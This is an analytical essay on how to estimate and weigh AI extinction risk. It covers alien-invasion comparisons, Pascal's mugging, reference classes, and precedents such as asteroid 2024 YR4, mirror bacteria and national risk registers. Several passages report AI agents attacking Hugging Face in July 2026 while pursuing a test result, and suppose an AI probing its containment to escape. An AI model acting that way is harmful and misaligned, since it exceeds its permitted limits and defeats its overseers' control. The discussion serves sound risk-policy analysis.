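William Nordhaus of Yale developed the main criticism, which is that the infinity comes from Weitzman's assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as income approaches zero. If that were true, a society would give up nearly everything it had to remove the smallest chance of ruin from any cause, and no society behaves that way. Weitzman saw the difficulty and considered limiting the loss with something like the value of a statistical life. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on where one sets the limit.

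Cost-benefit analysis that counts only the living puts a limit on the loss from extinction. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk that all Americans die is worth $34 trillion, and removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $3.4 billion. Both sums are large, but they differ by a factor of 10,000, so the probability matters. Weitzman's theorem can't supply that probability, and is more useful as a warning that analysts who choose a thin-tailed distribution to simplify the mathematics may leave out most of the expected harm.

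### Making a place for the unimagined

An analyst can add a line to the estimate for whatever it leaves out. Ord did this in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He put the risk over the next century at one in 10 from AI and one in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, the same as from engineered pandemics. An allowance like this is sensible, because someone listing the threats to humanity in 1900 would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. But Ord had no way of calculating one in 30, and a government can't work out from the figure what to do.

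*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that a risk that is already high, like Ord's 10%, can't really be a hundred times higher, but it could be orders of magnitude lower. That is another reason to record unimagined safeguards as well as unimagined dangers.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes a way to shrink the third group. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third group to the second. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates each scenario's probability and cost. The organisers publish the results, and the writers start on another scenario.

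American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to suppose that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the weight of explosive and the wind direction, and the insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. Carpenter and his co-authors sketch an AI equivalent, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars.

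The expected annual loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. If underwriters expect an attack once in 200 years and a loss of $40 billion, that is $200 million a year. An analyst who never does the exercise might still have thought of the attack. If the chance of that is $\pi$, her estimate is too low on average by

$$(1-\pi) \times \text{frequency} \times \text{cost},$$

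which comes to $150 million a year if $\pi$ is one quarter.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is the best part of the proposal. A vivid story can make an event seem likelier, and people who spent weeks writing one are poorly placed to judge its probability. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can decide that the probability is close to zero. The story's details are useful even if the probability is wrong, because they show where to intervene. In the subway case, a government could watch for suspicious requests to AI systems and sweep laboratories for the ingredients.

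Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters' estimates for an imagined disaster can't be checked against real losses. In their basic model, they assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but adding scenarios won't remove a bias that all the underwriters share. They also consider the possibility that overanxious underwriters exaggerate a danger so much that a regulator bans a technology. They warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what they haven't imagined.

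The method will probably work much better for a nerve agent attack than for extinction. Underwriters know something about hospital bills and railway closures, and can use that knowledge even for an attack that has never happened. They have no comparable knowledge of superintelligence, so their figure for extinction would be another subjective probability.

An analyst also can't avoid the problem by building the doubt into a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to calculate the probability of its own failure. Ord and colleagues agree that analysts can allow for mistakes in parts of an argument but can't fully allow for the whole argument being wrong, because that would take a higher-level argument, which could also be wrong. They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent theories that lead to the same answer, and having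 a separate team challenge the estimate.

Those checks worked fairly well for colliders, where physicists could test one argument against observations of old stars and another against theories of black hole evaporation. AI forecasters have fewer independent sources to compare, because many know one another's estimates and rely on the same few arguments. Until that changes, the allowance for unknown unknowns will depend on judgement. An analyst should list it separately so that a minister can see how much of the total estimate it makes up.

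## Alien invasion and other threats without direct evidence

Nobody can prove that hostile aliens won't reach Earth this century, but few people would make that danger a top government priority. Both sides in the debate about AI use the comparison. Some sceptics say the case for worrying about AI would work just as well for aliens, so it must be flawed. Some people who are worried about AI say that building superintelligence is very much like watching aliens approach.

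### What people use the comparison to argue

*Preparing for an AI Apocalypse*, which Hodan Omaar wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the *Statement on AI Risk* in the week it appeared in 2023. Omaar complained that the signatories gave no evidence or explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Such claims are hard to refute because something can be possible without being probable, so she applied the same reasoning to aliens. Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, many experts think intelligent life exists elsewhere, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might travel in search of planets to conquer. If such expert warnings justify slowing down AI, she argued, they also justify restricting spacecraft in case one attracts a hostile species.

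Omaar's comparison with alien invasion is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger becomes a priority as soon as experts call it possible and the harm would be total. It doesn't answer someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from aliens at one in a billion. To persuade that person, Omaar would have to show, rather than assume, that the two dangers are about equally unlikely.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use aliens to make two points. The first is that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasion. The second is that if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before taking the number seriously. They are right that a probability has no authority of its own, but that point applies equally to a forecast of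 0.01% and doesn't help anyone work out how likely a landing is.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines that astronomers have seen a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Humanity has never faced this before, so there is no record of how often such ships kill everyone, but that would reassure almost nobody. The example shows that a danger can be serious even without past cases to count.

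Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI to aliens who have announced that they are coming. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as Time recounts, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. Jones asks how people would feel if they learned that an alien spaceship was near Saturn and heading for Earth. He then quotes a question Russell asked in a January 2025 talk: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

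Hinton has compared AI to aliens in several ways. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised because the aliens spoke such good English. According to an interview summary by keenon, he thinks people should be as concerned as if a telescope had shown them an invasion fleet. By September 2026 he was saying "We're making alien beings", as quoted in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*.

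These versions suggest different policies. People can only prepare for aliens that are already on their way, as in Russell's email, but if they are making the aliens themselves, they can choose what kind to make or make none at all. Hinton told NDTV that developers shouldn't focus only on how intelligent the new beings are, and that a lot of money should go into finding out whether people can create AIs that will always care more about humans than about themselves.

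The comparison also encourages people to assume that AI will want to harm them, since aliens in films so often come to conquer. Whether it will is one of the main points in dispute. The science writer Philip Ball thinks familiar stories have already had too much influence, and argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

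Omaar and Alexander may hardly disagree about aliens. She would presumably want governments to respond to a 100-mile starship, and he gives no reason to spend money on starships that nobody has seen. They disagree about AI because he thinks it resembles the approaching ship, while she thinks no comparable threat has been seen yet.

### Has anyone sighted anything?

Five tests help to show how far AI resembles each of these cases.

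| Test | Alien invasion | Starship seen near Saturn | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source of the danger exist? | Nobody has found life beyond Earth | Yes | AI does, but superintelligence doesn't yet |
| Is there a mechanism? | Proposed ones, such as a first strike | Unknown, but the aliens can cross space | Proposed ones, such as an engineered pathogen |
| Are there early signs? | No | The ship itself | Some of losing control, none of an ability to cause extinction |
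| Is there a time frame? | About 500 million years in one model | Until the ship arrives | Disputed, from a few years to never |
| Can action change the outcome? | Perhaps, by not sending signals | Unknown | Yes, because people decide what to build |

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé makes an unusually serious case for worrying about aliens. He accepts that nobody has found life beyond Earth, but thinks the number of planets makes it very unlikely that humanity is alone. He cites one estimate that our galaxy contains about 36 civilisations able to communicate. He expects any advanced civilisation that humans meet to be an AI.

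Naudé's main mechanism is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu in which civilisations hide from one another because any that reveals itself risks destruction. He presents this as a game in which aliens who detect Earth can reply, stay silent or attack. Replying and staying silent are both worth nothing to them, but attacking removes a possible future rival. The aliens therefore do best by attacking, and Earth does best by never sending a signal. This result depends on the values he assigns. If trade or knowledge were worth more to the aliens than removing a rival, or if an attack might reveal their position to someone stronger, attacking might no longer be their best choice.

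For timing, Naudé cites a model in which humanity meets an expanding alien civilisation in about 500 million years. As a rough illustration, suppose such a meeting comes once every 500 million years on average, is equally likely in any year, and kills everyone. The chance of it in the next thirty years is then

$$\frac{30}{500{,}000{,}000} = 6 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 17 million. At $10 million a life, eliminating that risk would be worth about $200 million to the United States, or $7 million a year. Eliminating a 1% risk from AI would be worth $34 trillion. Nobody should put much trust in the one in 17 million, but it would have to be more than 100,000 times too low for aliens to deserve the same attention as a 1% risk. Cost-benefit analysis therefore doesn't lead to the absurd result Omaar describes, provided the analyst puts a probability on both dangers.

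IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Involving Advanced AI Could Trigger A Global Financial Collapse* reports that the financial expert Helen McCaw wrote to the governor of the Bank of England in 2026, asking for a contingency plan in case somebody proves that aliens exist. She feared that the news could cause bank failures and riots, whatever the aliens did. A central bank could write such a plan cheaply without treating invasion as a priority.

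AI does better than alien invasion on most of the tests, but the evidence is weaker than a starship sighted near Saturn would be. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, but several companies are openly spending enormous sums to build one. They might never succeed, but nobody has seen even comparable preparations for an alien invasion.

Experts also disagree about whether AI has a workable way to kill everyone. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review analysis, today's systems are far from capable of causing extinction. One contributor sees no realistic way for present AI to kill everyone, while another is more cautious. The limits of today's systems are less reassuring than they sound, because Hubinger and others who expect a catastrophe mostly don't expect present systems to cause it.

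The clearest difference between the two threats is that superintelligence will exist only if people build it, or build the systems that go on to build it, while people can't affect whether a hostile alien civilisation exists. Even someone who thought the two dangers equally unlikely would therefore have more reason to work on AI.

The apparent absence of aliens may also be evidence about AI. If life could start on $N$ planets, each with a chance $p$ of producing a civilisation like ours, and each such civilisation has a chance $q$ of colonising galaxies, the expected number of colonisers is $Npq$. Naudé takes $N$ to be more than $7 \times 10^{20}$. Since astronomers see no colonisers, $pq$ is probably tiny. If $p$ is tiny, humanity has already passed the hardest step, but if $q$ is tiny, something usually stops civilisations like ours, and Naudé suggests it could be superintelligence. This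 is weak evidence for that danger, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space too, and astronomers don't see that either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When Omaar wrote in 2023, people worried about AI had fewer early signs to point to. The most striking one since then is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), some people in technology think that seeing the attack as a preview of what is coming means attributing human traits to systems that only follow instructions. Hinton replies that agents have now learned to communicate with one another, which was science fiction a few years ago.

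The Hugging Face incident is good evidence against the belief that AI systems will stay within the limits their makers set. It also makes less important the common objection that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill people, and that it isn't clear AI has any. The agents did real damage while pursuing a test result, whether or not they can be said to have wanted anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to make this objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now treats such arguments as a starting point, says worried people have long had answers to them, and calls parts of the incident disturbing.

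But the incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm people or could kill anyone. In Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Hinton compares the attack to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident showed that a reactor's safeguards could fail, but gave no reason to think a reactor could end humanity. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack is evidence about losing control of AI, which is only one part of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

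Hinton expects an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster in 2026 or 2027, such as an attack that causes a massive power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people could recover from it and that it would make them take notice. People can at least check this prediction. If no such disaster happens by the end of 2027, they will have reason to trust his sense of timing less, though they won't have learned much about the risk in later decades.

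How far the Hugging Face attack should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely they think the attack was if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. If they think it was twice as likely, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 2%, and an estimate of 10% to about 18%. Someone who would expect such accidents from any complicated new software has no reason to change their estimate. To move a sceptic from one in a million to 10%, the attack would have to be more than 100,000 times as likely if AI will cause extinction, and nobody has a good argument for a ratio anywhere near that.

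### Other things people say could end humanity

One could try to judge the danger from AI by looking at how likely other alleged causes of extinction are. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff does this with the reference class "things that people argue can cause human extinction". He reasons that a compelling argument is basically all anyone has for the danger from AI, so other dangers with compelling arguments are a natural comparison. Killing every human is also hard by any method, and estimates for other threats give some idea of how hard.

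Alexander's two rival base rates are an example of what members of the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff thinks comparing such classes is still useful, because it shows which class somebody must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He tried several, including those in this table.

| Reference class | Lowest figure for 50 years | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
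| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Species that died out because a more capable species appeared | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

The highest figure for known threats comes from a single estimate that terrorists using biological weapons have about a one in 89,000 chance each year of killing eight billion people. That estimate extends the pattern of smaller attacks to attacks far larger than any in history. The other threats on his list are less likely. For example, one of his sources puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins civilisation or kills everyone at one in two million each year.

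Freitas-Groff suspects that the figures for known threats are too low for AI. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence could have goals and pursue survivors. Natural disasters are also a poor guide to man-made ones, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of the safety of colliders than it seemed. But he notes that the figures might instead be too high, because there is more evidence for the other threats than for AI.

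His selection also makes the class look more dangerous than its description suggests. He left out threats that nobody could estimate from data, so the list doesn't include alien invasion or the many prophecies of doom that came to nothing. He also counts asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and exploding stars that would destroy over 30% of the ozone layer, although some people might survive either.

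The other two classes give much higher figures, but they depend on choices that are just as hard to defend. The 67% is the proportion of groups of large animals, each made up of closely related species, that disappeared after humans arrived. For inventions, Freitas-Groff's method puts the chance of extinction at

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

after $n$ threatening inventions that didn't kill everyone. With seven earlier inventions the chance is 6.25%, and with 81 it is 0.61%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many old inventions somebody decides to call threatening.

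Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. He calls the work rough and encourages people to adjust the figures. The range is too wide to show whether AI should be a top priority, but it supports one of his conclusions, that people can worry about AI without accepting that an absurdly small probability justifies enormous sacrifices.

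### When the stakes swamp the probability

Omaar's comparison would be much harder to answer if the harm from extinction were large enough to make even a tiny probability matter. The harm can't be that large if an analyst counts only people alive today. A one in 17 million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 470 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary dangers cause. Analysts who also count future generations use much larger numbers.

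If future lives matter as much as present ones, most of the harm from extinction is that future people never get to live. In a 2003 passage that Naudé quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that for each century we delay colonising our part of the universe, about $10^{38}$ potential human lives are never lived. Extinction would prevent at least as many.

Suppose some action lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion. In expectation it saves

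$$10^{-24} \times 10^{38} = 10^{14}$$

lives. That is a hundred trillion, more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today. A government that accepted this calculation should prefer the action to saving everyone on Earth from certain death. But it could never find out whether the action really lowered the chance by one in a trillion trillion or raised it by the same amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument logically implies that extinction should be everyone's top priority all the time. They compare the argument to Pascal's wager on the existence of God. One traditional objection to the wager is that a different god might punish people for believing in the first one, and the gambler can't tell which of the two tiny probabilities is larger.

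Naudé unintentionally gives an AI version of that objection. He argues that humanity should develop AI faster because only a superintelligence might protect it from an alien one. Counting $10^{38}$ future lives would make this case for speeding up seem overwhelming, but it would do the same for the case for stopping, since AI itself could cause extinction. The size of the stakes can't settle which is right, so the two sides would still have to argue about the probabilities.

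The puzzle also arises with a finite reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this version "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it, so if Pascal cares only about expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

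### Ways to refuse the mugger

The simplest answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), partly because people live only once and can't count on a long run of gambles to average out. His own threshold is about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that one is right and the other wrong.

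A threshold also makes the decision to ignore a danger depend on how people divide it up. If AI could cause extinction in a hundred separate ways, each with a one in 20,000 chance, people following Buffon's rule would ignore every one of them, although together they add up to about 0.5%. The same problem arises when people share the work of prevention. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Suppose a thousand of them each contributed a reduction of one in a million. Under Buffon's rule, each could ignore their own contribution, and if they all did, nobody would do the work.

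Another answer is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Once the mugger's promises approach that limit, making them larger barely improves his offer. But someone who accepts such a limit may also have to refuse a good offer. If a world with ten billion happy people is already close to the limit, a policy that would allow a thousand times as many to live adds very little value, and even a tiny extra risk could be a reason to reject it.

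The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) why it is so hard to avoid conclusions of this kind. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of good life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that multiplies the number of years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999. That looks like an excellent exchange, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 exchanges her chance of living at all is

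$$0.999^{50{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22},$$

though she would live for an unimaginably long time if she won. She has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death, and every step looked sensible.

She can accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. She can refuse one of the exchanges, which they call timid, because she passes up an enormous gain to avoid a slightly larger risk. Or she can judge each ticket better than the one before but the last worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who adopts a threshold or a limit on value will refuse somewhere along the way, and so has to defend being timid.

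Hayden Wilkinson thinks being reckless may be the least bad choice. His *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a modest good for certain. One of his arguments is against putting a limit on the total value of everything that ever happens. With such a limit, the value of saving more lives today would depend on how close history has already come to it. A government might then have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing an AI policy, although nothing it does can affect them. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism, but fanaticism leaves people with no general protection against the mugger.

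A third answer is to demand stronger evidence for larger claims. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so anyone who claims to be is correspondingly unlikely to be right. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Most people would probably respond to him this way.

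Taken literally, though, this rule would prevent people from believing some true claims. During the Cuban missile crisis, the fate of a large part of humanity depended on the American and Soviet leaders. Someone who began with odds of billions to one against a person having that much influence would have needed extraordinary evidence to believe it, even with the missiles in place. The rule also doesn't solve Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, because the woman in it already knows the probability on each ticket.

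### Why 10% is not a mugging

People can take a 10% risk seriously without settling these arguments. In an interview quoted by Infobae, Hinton said that people wouldn't get on a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. They would refuse because 10% is a high chance of dying, whatever they thought about future generations. A 1% chance isn't tiny either. It is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today.

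Critics can still say that the 1% is wrong, or that nobody has justified it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's range of 10% to 20% unscientific and harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of objection and also a separate one, that the argument is a Pascal's wager. The second objection applies only to people who say preventing extinction should come first however small its probability.

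An estimate of one in a billion, by contrast, amounts to eight expected deaths worldwide, and eliminating the risk would be worth about $3.4 million to the United States. Justifying billions of dollars in spending would require counting future generations and then answering the Pascal's mugging objection. There is no sharp line between the two cases, but a minister can ask whether a policy would still be worth its cost if only people alive today counted.

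Even when a risk isn't tiny, a policy may reduce it only slightly. The $10 billion-a-year programme described earlier breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.009 percentage points, or about one in 11,000, which is just below Buffon's threshold. A road-safety programme with the same expected benefit would save roughly 30,000 people, because it would prevent thousands of separate accidents. The AI programme would have a one in 11,000 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the two programmes as equally good, but a government that ignored probabilities below Buffon's threshold would fund only the road-safety programme.

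## How governments have acted on threats without precedent

Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 was only a suggestion, but governments do use thresholds. Space agencies have agreed to warn the United Nations about any asteroid more than about 10 metres across that has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. For other dangers that have never materialised, scientists and officials have acted without a probability, or have left them off their lists because they couldn't estimate one.

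### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was about 60 metres across, three times the width of the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. That explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. An impact by 2024 YR4 could have devastated a city but couldn't have caused human extinction.

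Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, independently calculated the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Roughly, they found the orbits that fitted the telescope measurements, followed each one forward to that date, and calculated the share that hit Earth, giving more weight to orbits that fitted better. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives the first estimates as about 0.05%. The estimates passed 1% in late January 2025, and NASA's peaked at 3.1% on 18 February.

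The estimates rose because astronomers were narrowing down the asteroid's path, as ESA (2025) explained at the time. Suppose they know only that it will cross somewhere on a line 32 Earths long, with every position equally likely and Earth somewhere on the line. The chance of impact is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. A new measurement then rules out half of the line. If Earth is in the half that remains, the chance doubles to 6.2%, and if it isn't, the chance falls to zero. Either is equally likely, so the average is still 3.1%. A rising figure was therefore no reason to expect a further rise, and the first warning, IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4*, predicted that the figure would more likely fall below 1% than reach "a couple tens of percent". (IAWN is the International Asteroid Warning Network.)

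On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 0.004%. A day later, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put it at 0.001%.

Space agencies had agreed beforehand what they would do at different levels of risk.

| Threshold | What it calls for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% chance, larger than about 10 metres | A warning to the UN and its members | IAWN warned the UN on 29 January 2025, and the UN told its members the next day |
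| Over 1% chance, larger than 50 metres, impact within 50 years | Planning of possible space missions | Space agencies decided to wait until the end of April or early May |

IAWN had never issued such a warning outside an exercise. NASA also notified the emergency management agency, the Space Force and the State Department. The notices went out even though some officials in the American administration, which had taken office a week earlier, didn't know the procedure. That is a strong argument for agreeing on thresholds in advance.

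The response mainly took telescope time, with at least 63 observatories and other instruments producing more than 500 observations. NASA also considered using its Lucy spacecraft, but this carried significant costs and risks, and telescopes on the ground could achieve the same improvement within a month. The space agencies also put off mission planning, because they would lose little time by waiting a few months and the work might become unnecessary.

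The thresholds had one weakness, because a threshold that is sensible for warning governments can be too high for collecting evidence. Radar could have measured the asteroid's orbit very precisely, but the asteroid was within range only until about 29 December, before its risk rating had attracted much attention. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, thinks the Arecibo telescope could probably have ruled out the impact early on if it hadn't collapsed in 2020.

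The response to the asteroid shows that officials don't dismiss a risk of 1% to 3% as too small to act on, but it doesn't show that a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to stop AI. The 1% risk to a city led only to warnings and more observations, and nobody launched a spacecraft or evacuated anyone. The three centres' highest peak estimate was also only about a third above their lowest, 2.3%, whereas estimates of the probability of extinction from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The most important difference is that astronomers knew more measurements would settle the question, while AI forecasters have no comparable measurements to wait for.

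### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one of them. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and somebody might eventually assemble these into a living "mirror" bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger. Leading researchers in several countries, including several who had once been trying to make such a bacterium, now agree that nobody should, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that mirror life is thought to be 10 to 30 years away.

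The warning is based on biological mechanisms rather than a stated probability. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria work by fitting particular molecular shapes, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium could live on simple nutrients that have no mirror form, such as carbon dioxide, and would have few natural enemies. Infections might spread unchecked among people, animals and plants.

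Scientists can test parts of this argument. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would evade immune systems is less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that could test this without bringing anyone closer to making the bacteria. Without building something close to a superintelligence, AI researchers would find it much harder to test whether people could control one.

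In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned such projects, and several American funders have said they won't fund attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

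By February 2026 there was still no moratorium, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't adopted one. International organisations continued to warn of the risks. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that month, and Science Focus reported that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to make mirror life was growing. The United Nations University calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", which readers could take to mean almost any probability.

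Researchers and funders turned away from work on creating mirror life without agreeing on the probability that it would end in disaster. This is good evidence that people don't always need a number before they act, but these researchers and funders also had little to lose by stopping. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a minor subfield without much funding, and NTI's *Risky Business* says mirror life has no practical benefit. Drug developers want mirror molecules because the body breaks them down more slowly, but they can make them without creating a living organism.

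People disagree more when caution would mean giving up something useful. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could make such drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring mirror life closer. Fady would rather nobody made one, while others think its uses could justify it. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe says that many people involved think it is too early to intervene, and asks what signs would show that the time had come. Asteroid experts decided in advance which signs would call for action.

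### Microbes and signals from space

Governments have taken precautions against alien microbes since the 1960s, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they don't worry much about alien invasion. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harming Earth's environment with material from space. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to walk on the Moon for 21 days, although Apollo 11's crew had already opened their capsule at sea, where any microbes could have escaped. NASA ended the quarantines after Apollo 14, once scientists had found no life in the lunar samples.

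Mars is a likelier home for microbes, and space agencies plan stricter precautions for samples from there. In 2012 an expert group convened by the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one tiny unsterilised particle below one in a million. This doesn't require anyone to know whether Mars has life or whether that life would be dangerous. If those two chances are $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is the chance of a release, the chance of harm is about

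$$a \times b \times r.$$

Since $a$ and $b$ can't be more than 1, harm is no more likely than a release. Engineers can estimate $r$ by testing seals and containers, even though nobody can calculate $a$ or $b$.

AI regulators could try something similar by limiting the chance that a system escapes from the computers it is supposed to run on. But an AI system, unlike a microbe, might look for weaknesses in its containment, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Containment also offers little protection if people give the system access to the outside world to make it more useful.

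The International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles in 1989 for handling messages from intelligent aliens. Under these principles, astronomers who detect a signal should check it, announce it openly and not reply before international consultation. The principles aren't legally binding and cost almost nothing to follow. There is little more anyone can usefully do at present, because nobody knows what an alien invasion would involve.

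People decide whether and when to bring a sample back from Mars, so governments can set conditions beforehand, as they can for superintelligence. The rules on microbes are therefore a better precedent for AI than governments' lack of preparation for an alien invasion.

### National risk registers

British officials compare very different dangers in the National Risk Register, the public version of a more detailed government assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. For each risk, officials choose a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen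 has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

The likelihoods in the UK risk register cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change faster. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* welcomed the five-year period, which was previously two years. Extinction through misuse of AI would be assessed over two years as a malicious act, and extinction through an accidental loss of control over five.

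An older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), includes a plausibility test. To pass, a risk generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. For attacks, credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry one out was enough. Officials could also set a risk aside for later review because there wasn't enough evidence to assess it, which is the reverse of the precautionary principle.

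The risk of extinction from AI could pass the numerical part of this test. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% by 2050, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 93,000 a year, just above the test's minimum. Hubinger's figure is about a thousand times the minimum. But someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would say that neither figure is evidence.

British officials treat AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem instead of a single event. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) uses scenarios to cover 26 such risks, because officials consider traditional probability-based assessments less effective for them. Its entry on AI discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyber attacks and biological weapons, but not extinction or loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) says that the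 science and technology department has a separate AI risk register that includes loss of control. The government has therefore considered the danger, but the public register doesn't let anyone compare it with a pandemic on the same scale.

### How a short horizon hides a growing risk

A growing risk can look negligible when measured over only two or five years. For example, the yearly chance of some disaster might start at one in a million and double every three years. These figures are illustrative, not an estimate for AI.

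| Years from now | Chance that year | Chance over the five years from then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 62% |

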